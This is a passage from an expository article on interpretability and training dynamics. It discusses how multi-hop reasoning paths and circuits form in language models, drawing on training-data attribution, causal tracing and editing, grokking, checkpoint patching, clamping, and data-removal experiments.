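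Suppose a training recipe produces the chain through Texas with 70 seeds out of 100, but with only 20 when a certain set of documents is left out. The documents make the chain more likely, but a particular model among the 70 might have developed it without them, as 20 models did. Similarly, in the two-weight network, the training example lowers the output by 0.6 on average over the two starting points, but it doesn't lower the output by that amount in either run.

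Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the difference mathematically. Let $f$ be some measurement of the trained model, which varies between runs, and $\hat f$ a prediction of it from the data. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first term to zero. The second term comes from the randomness of training, so no prediction based on the data alone can remove it. To study one particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the order of the data, which makes the second term zero.

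The average outcome across runs may not be enough to answer questions about a training recipe. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the data. For example, removing some documents might change a recipe that always gives 50% accuracy into one that gives 0% in half of its runs and 100% in the other half. The mean would stay the same, but the accuracy of each run would change by 50 percentage points.

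The order of the data also matters. In *f-INE* (2025), the same example received a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared later. Biderman and colleagues say that later data has more influence, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task and the method. Either way, the finished model contains no obvious record of the order.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method estimates what one model owes to each example. Let $c$ be a list of weights for the training examples, where 1 means that an example counts as usual and 0 means that it is absent. The estimate is

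$$f(c) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1}) \cdot (c - \mathbf{1})$$

This is the same straight-line approximation as in attribution patching, with training examples in place of activations. The gradient must be computed back through every training step, so the method requires the original run or an exact replay of it. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small Google model, several times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the data. The predicted losses correlated at 0.97 with the actual ones, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

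The method has not worked as well over a full training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied it to a model with 86 million parameters, and the method's scores correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. For four 100-step windows starting from checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. Researchers can therefore sometimes tell what a short stretch of training contributed, even when they can't for the whole run.

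In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) say it is unclear how someone who has only the finished model could determine what each example contributed during training. They propose instead measuring how sensitive the model is to each example. To do this, a researcher trains the finished model a little further, once with the example and once without it, and compares the results.

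Sensitivity can be very different from contribution. The two-weight network already fits its only training example perfectly, so further training changes nothing, whether the example is included or left out. The sensitivity is therefore zero in both runs, although the example had raised the output by 6 in one and lowered it by 7.3 in the other. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes a related criticism of influence functions, which use the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. They can't separate an example's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning.

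### Where a model can be edited

Patching results can also fail to show things about the weights that are unrelated to how they formed, such as which layer is best to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit with ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layer in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

In one study, researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, five layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers each time. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at the layers where the tracing effect was largest.

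At layer 6, the default layer for editing this model, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing located there. In most layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's scores varied little, averaging above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

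Tracing was most informative when the researchers edited the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. This task closely resembles causal tracing, yet even here tracing added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can store a fact, although only some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. In their view, causal tracing shows where the model carries factual information during a run, which is a different question from where best to change the weights. Their experiments used short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

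*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. The best possible edits at these heads changed the model's answers very effectively, but those at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. The success of an edit was therefore not evidence that the chosen heads had a special role.

These results are about editing a finished model, although they are sometimes taken as a warning about claims of how knowledge forms. An edit changes the finished weights directly, in whatever way the researcher chooses. In the two-weight network, doubling either weight raises the output for $x = 1$ from 6 to 12, so the success of an edit does not show which weight training changed more. Even if causal tracing had picked the best layer to edit for every fact, we would still not know how training put the facts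 there.

### How much guidance a finished path gives

Patching can give some guidance about how a path formed, as the two-weight network shows. Its final weights are $(2, 3)$, and gradient flow keeps $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ constant, so anyone who knows that gradient flow produced these weights can infer that the difference was 5 at the start. This rules out a start at $(1, 1)$, for instance, which would have led to $(\sqrt 6, \sqrt 6)$. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) proves a matrix version of this law for linear networks with two layers of weights, and *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (2018) uses the same quantity to identify possible training trajectories. Language models are non-linear and train in finite steps, so the law doesn't carry over directly. Even in the two-weight network, it does not show whether the path grew or weakened.

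The path in a finished language model at least shows what an explanation of how the path formed must cover. If the swap from Texas to California works and passes the controls, training must at some point have produced weights that select a capital according to the state.

A known mechanism also gives researchers something to track during training. Biderman and colleagues describe induction heads as a success of this approach. Once researchers knew what these heads did, they could watch them form abruptly early in training, as the model became better at using patterns in its prompt. Later work found that models rely on these heads less as they memorise individual tasks. Researchers can also use a finished mechanism to decide what to test. In the grokking study that Pan and colleagues summarise, patching suggested an explanation based on training.

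Many practical questions don't involve training. A company may want to know whether its current model uses a shortcut for Dallas, or whether disabling a component will stop a particular error, and neither answer depends on whether the path grew or weakened during training. Biderman and colleagues grant that explaining why a model gave a certain output has some use, for example in product assurance and compliance.

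Biderman and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. The first is that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as models keep improving. They reply that such fixes don't reliably generalise and that nobody can anticipate failures without a predictive theory. The second is that networks are too complex for a theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that scaling laws already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget. The third is the hope that AI systems will do the research, even if people can't follow the results. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses better models with better understanding. The fourth is that safety work can't wait for a theory. They agree that short-term measures are often necessary, but argue that many recurring failures come from relying on them.

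These views concern how much someone needs to know about a path's formation, which depends on their purpose. None of them implies that a finished path shows how it formed.

Patching a finished model gives limited guidance about how its paths formed. It can rule out some histories and suggest others to test, but only when combined with assumptions about how training works. Suppose a developer finds the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and wants the next model to chain the two facts instead. She could reasonably try removing documents that mention both cities, but she would have to train a model to find out whether this works, because the result depends on what the model learns from the remaining text.

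## Intervening on activations during training

A researcher who has checkpoints can run the same patching experiment on each of them. For the Dallas prompt, she could swap Texas for California at every checkpoint and record how often the answer changes to "Sacramento". Suppose, to take invented numbers, that this happens 5% of the time after 40 billion tokens of training and 80% of the time after 60 billion. Somewhere between those two points, the model began to use the state to choose the capital. If she patches several places in the model, she can also work out which parts of the path formed first.

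This doesn't tell her what caused the change. Between 40 and 60 billion tokens, the model may also have learned the capitals of more states, and the learning rate may have fallen. Either of these, or something else, could have led the model to form the path. She runs an experiment on each checkpoint when she patches it, but when she compares checkpoints, she is only observing what training did.

At early checkpoints, before the model has learned to answer the Dallas and Oakland prompts differently, the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, so the usual patching score means little. Patching can therefore show when a path starts to affect the answer, but some parts of the path may have formed earlier.

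### A model that moves from memorising to chaining

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by patching questions that the model already answered correctly. (They are a different group from the one that mapped the "John and Mary" circuit.)

The dataset had 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, each linking it to a random entity, for 40,000 facts in total. In training, 5% of the facts, called out-of-distribution, appeared only on their own. The other 38,000, called in-distribution, also appeared inside two-hop questions. Each question gave a starting entity and two relations, as in "Dallas, state containing, capital of", and the model had to predict the final entity.

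Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch. In one run, it fitted over 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out questions about in-distribution facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of these questions correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions built from out-of-distribution facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, having never risen.

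The length of the delay depended on the ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\text{two-hop facts in training}}{\text{in-distribution single facts}}$$

The run above used $\phi = 7.2$. At $\phi = 18$, the model reached 96.7% on held-out questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay disappeared. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but kept $\phi$ the same, the delay, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. They conclude that the make-up of the data matters rather than its size.

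However, a higher ratio also means that training covers more of the possible questions. Each entity has about 19 in-distribution facts, so there are about 19 possible two-hop questions for each such fact. A ratio of 18 covers roughly 95% of them, and a ratio of 7.2 covers 38%. Changing the number of entities doesn't change this share, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of coverage.

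### The same patches before and after grokking

Wang and colleagues ran the patching experiments on 300 two-hop questions from the training set, with $\phi = 9$. The model answered these questions correctly throughout grokking, so any change in the patching results had to come from a change in how it reached the answers.

To test the state at the first relation's position after layer 5, they ran the same question with a different first relation, inserted the state from that run into the normal run, and counted how often the model's top answer changed. They did this for layers 1 to 7 at all three positions and at successive checkpoints.

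The state at the first relation had very little effect on the answer at the start of grokking, but a large effect by the end. The logit lens showed, however, that the bridge entity was already prominent in that state at the start. In terms of the running example, "Texas" was decodable before the model used it to find the capital. During grokking, the second relation also became easier to decode at the last position after layer 5.

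The path in the fully trained model worked like this:

1. In layers 1 to 5, the model looks up the first fact and stores the bridge entity at the first relation's position.
2. The last position keeps the second relation until layer 5.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the model combines the two and looks up the final entity.

Wang and colleagues infer that the second hop formed during grokking and that the model had mostly memorised its answers before then. Someone using only the logit lens might have concluded that the whole path formed earlier than it did.

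Their patches don't fully establish what the state carried. A patch counted as having an effect if it changed the top answer at all, even if the new answer wasn't the correct one for the new bridge entity. The donor also had a different first relation, so the state could have carried that relation as well as the bridge entity. Donors that reach the same bridge entity by another route would help settle this.

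### Why the second hop might form late

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much the model has to store. Let $N$ be the number of in-distribution facts. Memorising takes $N$ single facts and $\phi N$ two-hop facts. Chaining takes at most two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers:

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1 + \phi)N, \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \le 2N$$

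With $N = 38{,}000$ and $\phi = 9$, this comes to 380,000 facts for memorising and at most 76,000 for chaining. The model learns to memorise first, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights during training, which favours solutions that need less storage. The advantage of chaining increases with $\phi$ and doesn't depend on $N$, which fits the results on the speed of grokking.

The same account explains the failure on out-of-distribution facts. No training question used these facts for a second hop, so training did not lead the model to store a copy in the upper layers. On the failed questions, Wang and colleagues could still decode the bridge entity and the second relation in the expected places after layer 5. The first hop had apparently worked, but the upper layers lacked the second fact. They suggest this could also be why Yang and colleagues found better evidence for the first hop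 than for the second in LLaMA-2.

The patches showed that the second hop became stronger as the model began to generalise, but they couldn't show that storage requirements drove the change. To test that explanation, Wang and colleagues trained more models with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay made grokking faster and weaker decay made it slower, as the explanation predicts. This is only moderate support, because weight decay affects everything a model learns.

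Wang and colleagues ran a more specific test concerning where the model stores facts. They made the last four layers share weights with the first four, so that any fact stored in the lower half would also be available in the upper half. This model did learn to answer questions about out-of-distribution facts, though much more slowly than questions about in-distribution ones.

They also trained the standard transformer to compare two entities, for example by age. This also requires two facts, but the model can look them up in parallel in the lower layers and doesn't need a second copy of either. On this task, the model generalised to out-of-distribution facts after grokking, even without shared weights.

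This is the best example of patching guiding an account of how a two-hop path forms. Patching located the part of the path that was missing at first, and that location suggested an explanation that led to predictions about new training runs. The shared weights still leave some doubt about the explanation, because they let the upper layers reuse everything in the lower layers, including the operations for looking up facts. Ye and colleagues later ran a cleaner test, which kept the standard architecture and changed only whether a fact appeared as a second hop in training.

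The setting is also artificial. Real text contains no fixed ratio of two-hop facts to single-hop facts, and names often have several tokens. Giving each invented entity two tokens, shared with other entities, delayed generalisation further but didn't prevent it.

Paths may also form at different times for different questions. Pan and colleagues cite work on large-scale pretraining in which the shift from memorising to generalising happened at different times in different domains. If paths vary in this way, finding when the Dallas path formed might not show when the path for a question about films did.

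Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that one mechanism similarly replaced another when the prompt supplied the facts. They trained a three-layer transformer on two-hop questions mixed with distracting statements. For a long time the model guessed at random among the candidates, then its accuracy jumped to 100%. They reverse-engineered both mechanisms. According to Pan and colleagues, the later mechanism explicitly retrieves the intermediate entity. The order of the two phases doesn't show that the model had to guess before it could learn to chain the facts.

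### Changing heads in a stable circuit

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive comparison of checkpoints for pretrained language models. It covers the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each, over 300 billion tokens of training. Its four tasks include the "John and Mary" sentences and the completion of a range of years with a later year, but no two-hop questions.

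They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG, the gradient-based estimate of patching described earlier, to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then used path patching to check the roles of particular heads.

Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to complete year ranges followed. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the "John and Mary" sentences. These dates are approximate because, after the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so only about four fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. If two heads formed between the same pair of checkpoints, this data can't show which came first.

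The heads that performed a given function also changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head stopped helping to continue sequences just as a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance remained stable. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have contributed to this stability, but they didn't test it.

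To find out whether the overall method had changed too, they divided the "John and Mary" circuit into three steps. For each step, they used path patching to compare the effect of the expected heads with the effect of all the heads that could have influenced it. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect. The name mover and copy suppression heads, which produce the final answer, accounted for more than 70%. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

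This is good evidence that the model kept using the method once it had it, but weaker evidence about how the method formed. Tigges and colleagues derived the three steps from the finished model, so they had no measure for a different method the model might have used earlier. They also started measuring only once every type of head was present, and they say circuits found at checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

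The similar timing across model sizes has at least two possible explanations. The heads may need a certain amount of training to develop regardless of model size, or the timing may depend on how often the relevant patterns occur in the training text, which was the same for all the Pythia models. Comparing the checkpoints can't distinguish between these explanations, but training the models on different data could.

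### Latent thoughts along a training run

Removing the latent thoughts from the finished Coconut model that Aswal and colleagues studied barely changed its answers on a graph task. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, studied how such a model reaches that point during training. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on ProsQA, which gives a list of statements such as "Every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Their version of Coconut replaced one more written step with a latent thought every five epochs, up to six latent thoughts.

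They edited one statement in each of 405 test questions so that the other category became the correct answer. Responsiveness is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model switched to the new answer after the edit. Separately, they replaced all the latent thoughts with random noise of the same magnitude and counted how often the answer changed.

| Epoch | Latent thoughts | Accuracy | Responsiveness | Answers changed by noise |
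|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 72.0% | 10.1% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68.3% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 37.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 16.6% | 0.0% |

As Coconut's accuracy rose, its answers responded less and less to changes in the facts it was supposed to reason from. Responsiveness was also low in the finished CODI model, which trains with all six latent thoughts from the start, but it had never been high. It was zero after the first epoch, still below 1% after 18, and only 3.8% at the end.

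Jin and colleagues present the declining effect of noise as the internal counterpart of the declining responsiveness. Both fall over the whole run, but in the epoch when responsiveness dropped by about 31 percentage points, the effect of noise barely changed. In two runs with other seeds, responsiveness dropped by 45 and 39 points at the same transition, while the effect of noise rose slightly in one and fell slightly in the other.

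A more sensitive measure did change at that point. Among edited questions that the model stopped answering correctly, the amount by which noise weakened its preferred answer fell from 1.71 to 0.58, in units of log probability. But it also fell from 1.93 to 0.92 for questions that the model answered correctly at both epoch 15 and epoch 48. Jin and colleagues also swapped latent thoughts between the original and edited versions of each question. Only 2 of 2,430 answers changed, whether they swapped the first two thoughts or all of them. The model could read the statements in either case, so it may have based its answers on those.

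The trend also differs between tasks. When Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on school mathematics problems with two answer choices, the share of answers changed by noise fell from 31.6% to 10.1%. When they trained it on the same problems without choices, the share rose from 64.1% to 87.4%. A model that can give any number has many more ways to change its answer, which may explain why the share was higher without choices, but not why it rose.

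To find the cause of the drop on ProsQA, Jin and colleagues kept the model at two latent thoughts for six more epochs. Its responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell from 65% to 44% in the first epoch with three latent thoughts. The drop therefore came from replacing another written step, not just from training for longer.

They then trained each latent thought to predict the first token of the concept that the replaced step would have reached. At the end of a shortened schedule, responsiveness was 30%, compared with 10% without this change, and accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. A model that wrote out its steps was still much more responsive, at 73%. Jin and colleagues call these changes a proof of concept because they tested them on one task and one model.

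### Holding an activation fixed while the model learns

Researchers can also intervene on activations during training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) use a method they call clamping. They fix chosen activations to a set value or pattern at every training step while the rest of the network learns. If learning speeds up, the clamped part had been slowing the rest down.

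The two-weight network from the previous section, where $w_1$ changes at the rate $w_2(6 - w_2 w_1)$, shows why this can work. If both weights start at 0.01, this rate is only about 0.06, because the error signal reaches $w_1$ through the tiny $w_2$. Both weights stay small for a while, and then each speeds up the other. If we hold $w_2$ at 3 from the start, the rate becomes

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 9(2 - w_1)$$

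The initial rate is now about 18, and $w_1$ approaches 2 without a plateau. So a sudden improvement during training can come from parts that would each learn gradually if the others were already in place.

Singh and colleagues studied a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the same characters without a label. The model first learned to guess between the two labels, which gave about 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, it formed induction heads and soon reached 99.99%. In this model, the first layer passes information about each character to the label after it, and the second layer finds the matching character's label and copies it.

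They clamped different parts of this process in a version with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start of training | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop in the loss over about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
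| The first layer and matching | Smooth, with no plateau |
| The first layer and copying | Close to smooth |

They conclude that the sudden improvement comes from three parts learning together: the first layer, the matching and the copying. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two. Clamping also showed that using more kinds of characters slowed the matching but not the copying, while using more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Either change delayed the induction heads, so their timing alone wouldn't have shown which part was responsible.

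Singh and colleagues also found that heads can matter for learning even when the finished model doesn't need them. After training, removing the strongest of the eight heads in the full model's second layer lowered accuracy by only 1%, and removing any other one had almost no effect. When they trained the model again with only one of these heads active from the start, each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full set. A researcher who patched the finished model might have dismissed most of these heads as irrelevant.

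A clamped run is still artificial because it gives the model a perfect component from the first step, before the other parts would normally have any useful input. The results show what each part's learning depends on under those conditions, but not the exact order of events in an ordinary run.

### Suppressing a structure, and what remains to be tried for two-hop paths

Researchers can also try to stop a component from forming instead of supplying one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), co-written by Saphra, studies masked language models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides. During training, some of the models' attention heads abruptly come to link grammatically related words. The models acquire their grammatical abilities in a second abrupt transition soon afterwards.

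That order suggests that the abilities depend on the structure, but something else that changed at the time could also have produced both. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that affects how much of the structure the model develops. Biderman and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that the internal structure precipitates the learning of grammatical rules. As Singh and colleagues point out, an added loss term is less precise than a clamp because it acts on the activations only through the weights. It may therefore also change other things the model learns.

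None of these studies clamps or suppresses part of a two-hop path in this way. The closest are Wang and colleagues, whose transformer uses shared weights to make facts from the lower layers available higher up, and Jin and colleagues, who gave latent thoughts extra training targets. Singh and colleagues leave combining clamping with path patching to future work.

Wang and colleagues' synthetic task would be a good place to try this. Throughout training, a researcher could set the hidden state at the first relation's position after layer 5 to a fixed code for the correct bridge entity. If grokking still took as long, the first hop can't have caused the delay. The checkpoints suggest this result, since the bridge entity could already be decoded from that state when grokking began.

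She could also block attention from the last position to the first relation in layers 6 to 8 throughout training, so that the model could not pass the bridge entity along its usual route. If the model memorised but never generalised, that route would be necessary for chaining in this architecture. If it did generalise, the original model's path would be only one of several that training could have produced, and she could patch the new model to find the route it used.

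## Changing the training data to find what forms the path

Patching checkpoints can show when a model starts to use "Texas", but we have to retrain the model on different data to find out which training examples led it to do so. Ye and colleagues patched a small transformer as it learned to answer two-hop questions, then repeated the training without some of the facts.

### Three phases of training

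Ye and colleagues extended the synthetic task from Wang and colleagues' study of grokking. They kept its size (2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts) and trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch. The training data included 273,600 two-hop questions. As in Wang and colleagues' study, in-distribution facts appeared both on their own and in two-hop questions, while out-of-distribution facts appeared only on their own.

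Either hop of a test question can use either kind of fact, so there are four combinations. In the first phase of training, the model memorised its training data and could answer almost no new questions. Later it learned two of the four combinations:

| First hop | Second hop | When the model learned to answer |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Second phase |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Third phase |
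| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Never |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Never |

Suppose the model has seen "Dallas is in Texas" only as a single fact, but has seen the capital of Texas used in other two-hop questions. It will eventually be able to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in. It will never learn to do so if the capital of Texas is the fact it has seen only on its own. The third phase was slow, and Ye and colleagues allowed up to three weeks of training for it.

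### A patch that predicts a new answer

To find where the model represents the bridge entity, Ye and colleagues used a method they call cross-query semantic patching. It is an interchange intervention between two questions with different relations. The donor question is $(e_1, r_1, r_2)$ and the question receiving the patch is $(e_5, r_6, r_7)$. If the inserted state carries the donor's bridge entity, the model should answer

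$$r_7(r_1(e_1))$$

For example, the donor could be "Oakland, state containing, capital of", and the other question "Dallas, country containing, motto of". The researcher copies the hidden state at the donor's first relation to the same position in the Dallas question. If that hidden state encodes California, the model should answer "Eureka", California's motto, which is not the normal answer to either question.

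Ye and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if the model gave exactly the predicted answer. This is a stricter test than that of Wang and colleagues, who counted any change in the top answer. Ye and colleagues tried every layer and position, and the patches worked mainly at the first relation's position in the middle layers. For later measurements they used layer 5, where Wang and colleagues had also found the bridge entity.

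In the first phase, patches almost never succeeded at any location. Yet the bridge entity was already decodable at layer 5 for most questions. Ye and colleagues decoded it in two ways. They applied the logit lens directly, and they also inserted the state into a random question and decoded it after the remaining layers had processed it:

| Fact used for the first hop | Decoding method | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
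|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Logit lens | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | Logit lens | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| In-distribution | After the remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | After the remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

This is good evidence that a model can have a decodable bridge entity without being able to chain facts. It doesn't show that the state was faulty, because a model that has only memorised its training questions has no general second hop, so the patch would fail even if the state represented California perfectly.

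Ye and colleagues also claim that decodability did not differ between the two kinds of fact in the second phase, when the model could use only in-distribution facts for the first hop. Their figures support this for one method (99.9% and 98.6%) but not for the logit lens, which showed a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Decodability may therefore follow the model's progress more closely than they suggest.

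### Removing facts from the training data

The patches couldn't show which training examples the chain depended on, so Ye and colleagues changed the training data. They first removed all the single facts and trained only on two-hop questions. The model still learned to answer new questions about in-distribution facts, but it learned to do so much earlier when the training data included the in-distribution single facts.

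A model can learn to go through Texas without ever seeing that Dallas is in Texas. If Dallas and Houston have the same answer for every second relation (the same capital, the same motto and so on), the model can treat them alike after the first hop without needing a name for what they share.

In another run, Ye and colleagues removed only some of the single facts and kept the two-hop questions that used them. The model inferred the missing facts. In the running example, it would complete "Dallas, state containing" with "Texas" because "Texas" was the answer for other cities in the training data. This ability appeared at the same time as the ability to answer new two-hop questions.

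The result was different when they removed all in-distribution single facts but kept the out-of-distribution ones. At first the model could name some of the bridge entities it had never seen as answers, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising. Someone who tracked only the decoded entities might have concluded that the two-hop chain was deteriorating.

The clearest result is that the model failed test questions that needed a fact for the second hop if no training question had used it there, even though the model had used these facts for the first hop in training. Its accuracy on other questions didn't change. The results were the same when the training data also included the facts on their own. The architecture and the rest of the data stayed the same, so this is direct evidence of what training contributes to the second hop.

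Among the facts that did appear as second hops, the model learned to use the more frequent ones earlier in training. This is weaker evidence because Ye and colleagues didn't set the frequencies themselves, but it supports the same conclusion.

To meet the "query-level training match" requirement, the model needs only to have seen the fact as the second hop of some question. It doesn't need to have seen the exact test question. If training includes "Houston, state containing, capital of", the model can learn to answer the same question about Dallas.

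Even this requirement can be relaxed. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a similar model on a smaller task with 200 entities and 20 relations. They also showed it each individual fact in a second format, with a placeholder token in front that moves the fact to the position the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. The model then learned to answer questions built entirely from out-of-distribution facts, which it had never seen in a two-hop question. Without the extra format, its accuracy on these questions stayed near zero.

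The extra format alone was not enough. The model failed on out-of-distribution questions if only the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format, and it failed on all two-hop questions if it saw none in training. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the in-distribution facts link the new format to the chain that the model learns from two-hop questions. Together with Ye and colleagues' results, this suggests that the later layers have to learn a fact in a form they can use for the second hop, and that two-hop questions are only one way to teach that form. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model reaches the new answers by the same path, so patching the new model would be a useful next step.

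### How much the clusters explain

Ye and colleagues explain their results by how the model arranges its states. They collected the layer 5 states from questions that reach the same bridge entity by different routes. For Texas, these would include "Dallas, state containing" and "Houston, state containing". In the first phase, the states pointed in many directions. Later they formed a tight cluster. For a bridge entity $b$, the measure is

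$$\text{cohesion}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the states that reach $b$ through in-distribution facts and $\bar h$ is their average. A second measure, alignment, compares states that reach $b$ through out-of-distribution facts with the same average. Cohesion rose along with accuracy in the second phase, and alignment rose along with accuracy in the third.

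The patches don't show whether the hidden state still holds "Oakland" and "state containing" as separate pieces of information. The clusters suggest that the model has already combined them by layer 5, since otherwise there would be no obvious reason for different routes to California to produce similar hidden states.

They also fit the difference between the hops. "Dallas, state containing" produces the same state whether or not a second relation follows, so training on single facts shapes the state that the second hop uses. Ye and colleagues argue that this training gradually moves the out-of-distribution states into the existing clusters, where the second hop can use them. Nothing similar happens for the second hop, because "Texas, capital of" and "Dallas, state containing, capital of" begin differently.

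Two more experiments support this account. In the first, a model trained without the in-distribution single facts never learned to use out-of-distribution facts for the first hop. In the second, Ye and colleagues varied the share of facts that were in-distribution. With 80%, the model reached the third phase, and alignment and accuracy rose together, but with 50% or 30%, both stayed low. However, they kept the number of two-hop questions per in-distribution fact constant, so the runs with fewer such facts also had fewer two-hop questions.

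The training runs show that the data affects both the clusters and the accuracy, but not that the clusters produce the accuracy. Ye and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that successful reasoning "correlates" with clustering, which is accurate, but in the body of the paper they call clustering necessary but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it is not sufficient. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in a three-hop version of the task, the clusters formed early while accuracy rose only gradually, presumably because the later hops took longer to learn. To show that clustering is necessary, one would have to prevent it during training, for example with a penalty on cohesion, and check whether the model still learned to chain facts.

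Ye and colleagues call the model's success with out-of-distribution first hops illusory because it is a side effect of training on other facts. This confuses how the ability formed with what the model does. In the third phase, patching in states derived from out-of-distribution facts also produced the predicted answers, so the model seems to use these states as bridge entities.

### The identity bridge

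In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) used a patch to look directly for the missing link. Their training data normally contained only the single facts for each hop, with no two-hop questions. In the running example, the model would learn that "Dallas, state containing" leads to "Texas" and that "Texas, capital of" leads to "Austin".

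Lin and colleagues took the hidden state at "state containing" from the first prompt and inserted it at the position of "Texas" in the second. If the model treated this hidden state as equivalent to "Texas", it should still answer "Austin". In a GPT-2 model, this failed completely for facts that hadn't appeared in two-hop questions. They concluded that the model had learned "Texas" separately as an output and as an input, since nothing in training required the two to match.

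Lin and colleagues' remedy, which they call the identity bridge, is to add training examples in which the bridge entity is both the prompt and the answer, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas". With these examples, models answered two-hop questions without having seen any in training. When Lin and colleagues kept only some of the examples, accuracy closely matched the proportion kept.

The improvement depended on the complexity of the task, defined as the number of different two-hop answers for each starting entity. At a complexity of 1, Dallas would lead only to Austin. At a complexity of 2, it might lead to Austin through its state and to Washington through its country. Models built in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma had almost perfect accuracy at a complexity of 1, but accuracy fell steadily as complexity rose to 9. GPT-2's accuracy fell in the same way. Venuto and Venuto also tried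 the identity bridge without two-hop questions on their own task, where each entity has 20 relations, and the model didn't learn to chain facts at all.

### Why the model links Dallas to Austin

To explain why the identity bridge works, Lin and colleagues analyse a much simpler model with one layer and uniform attention. Each input token has a row of scores, with one score for each possible output, and the model adds up the rows of the tokens in the prompt:

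$$z = W_{\text{Dallas}} + W_{\text{state containing}} + W_{\text{capital of}}$$

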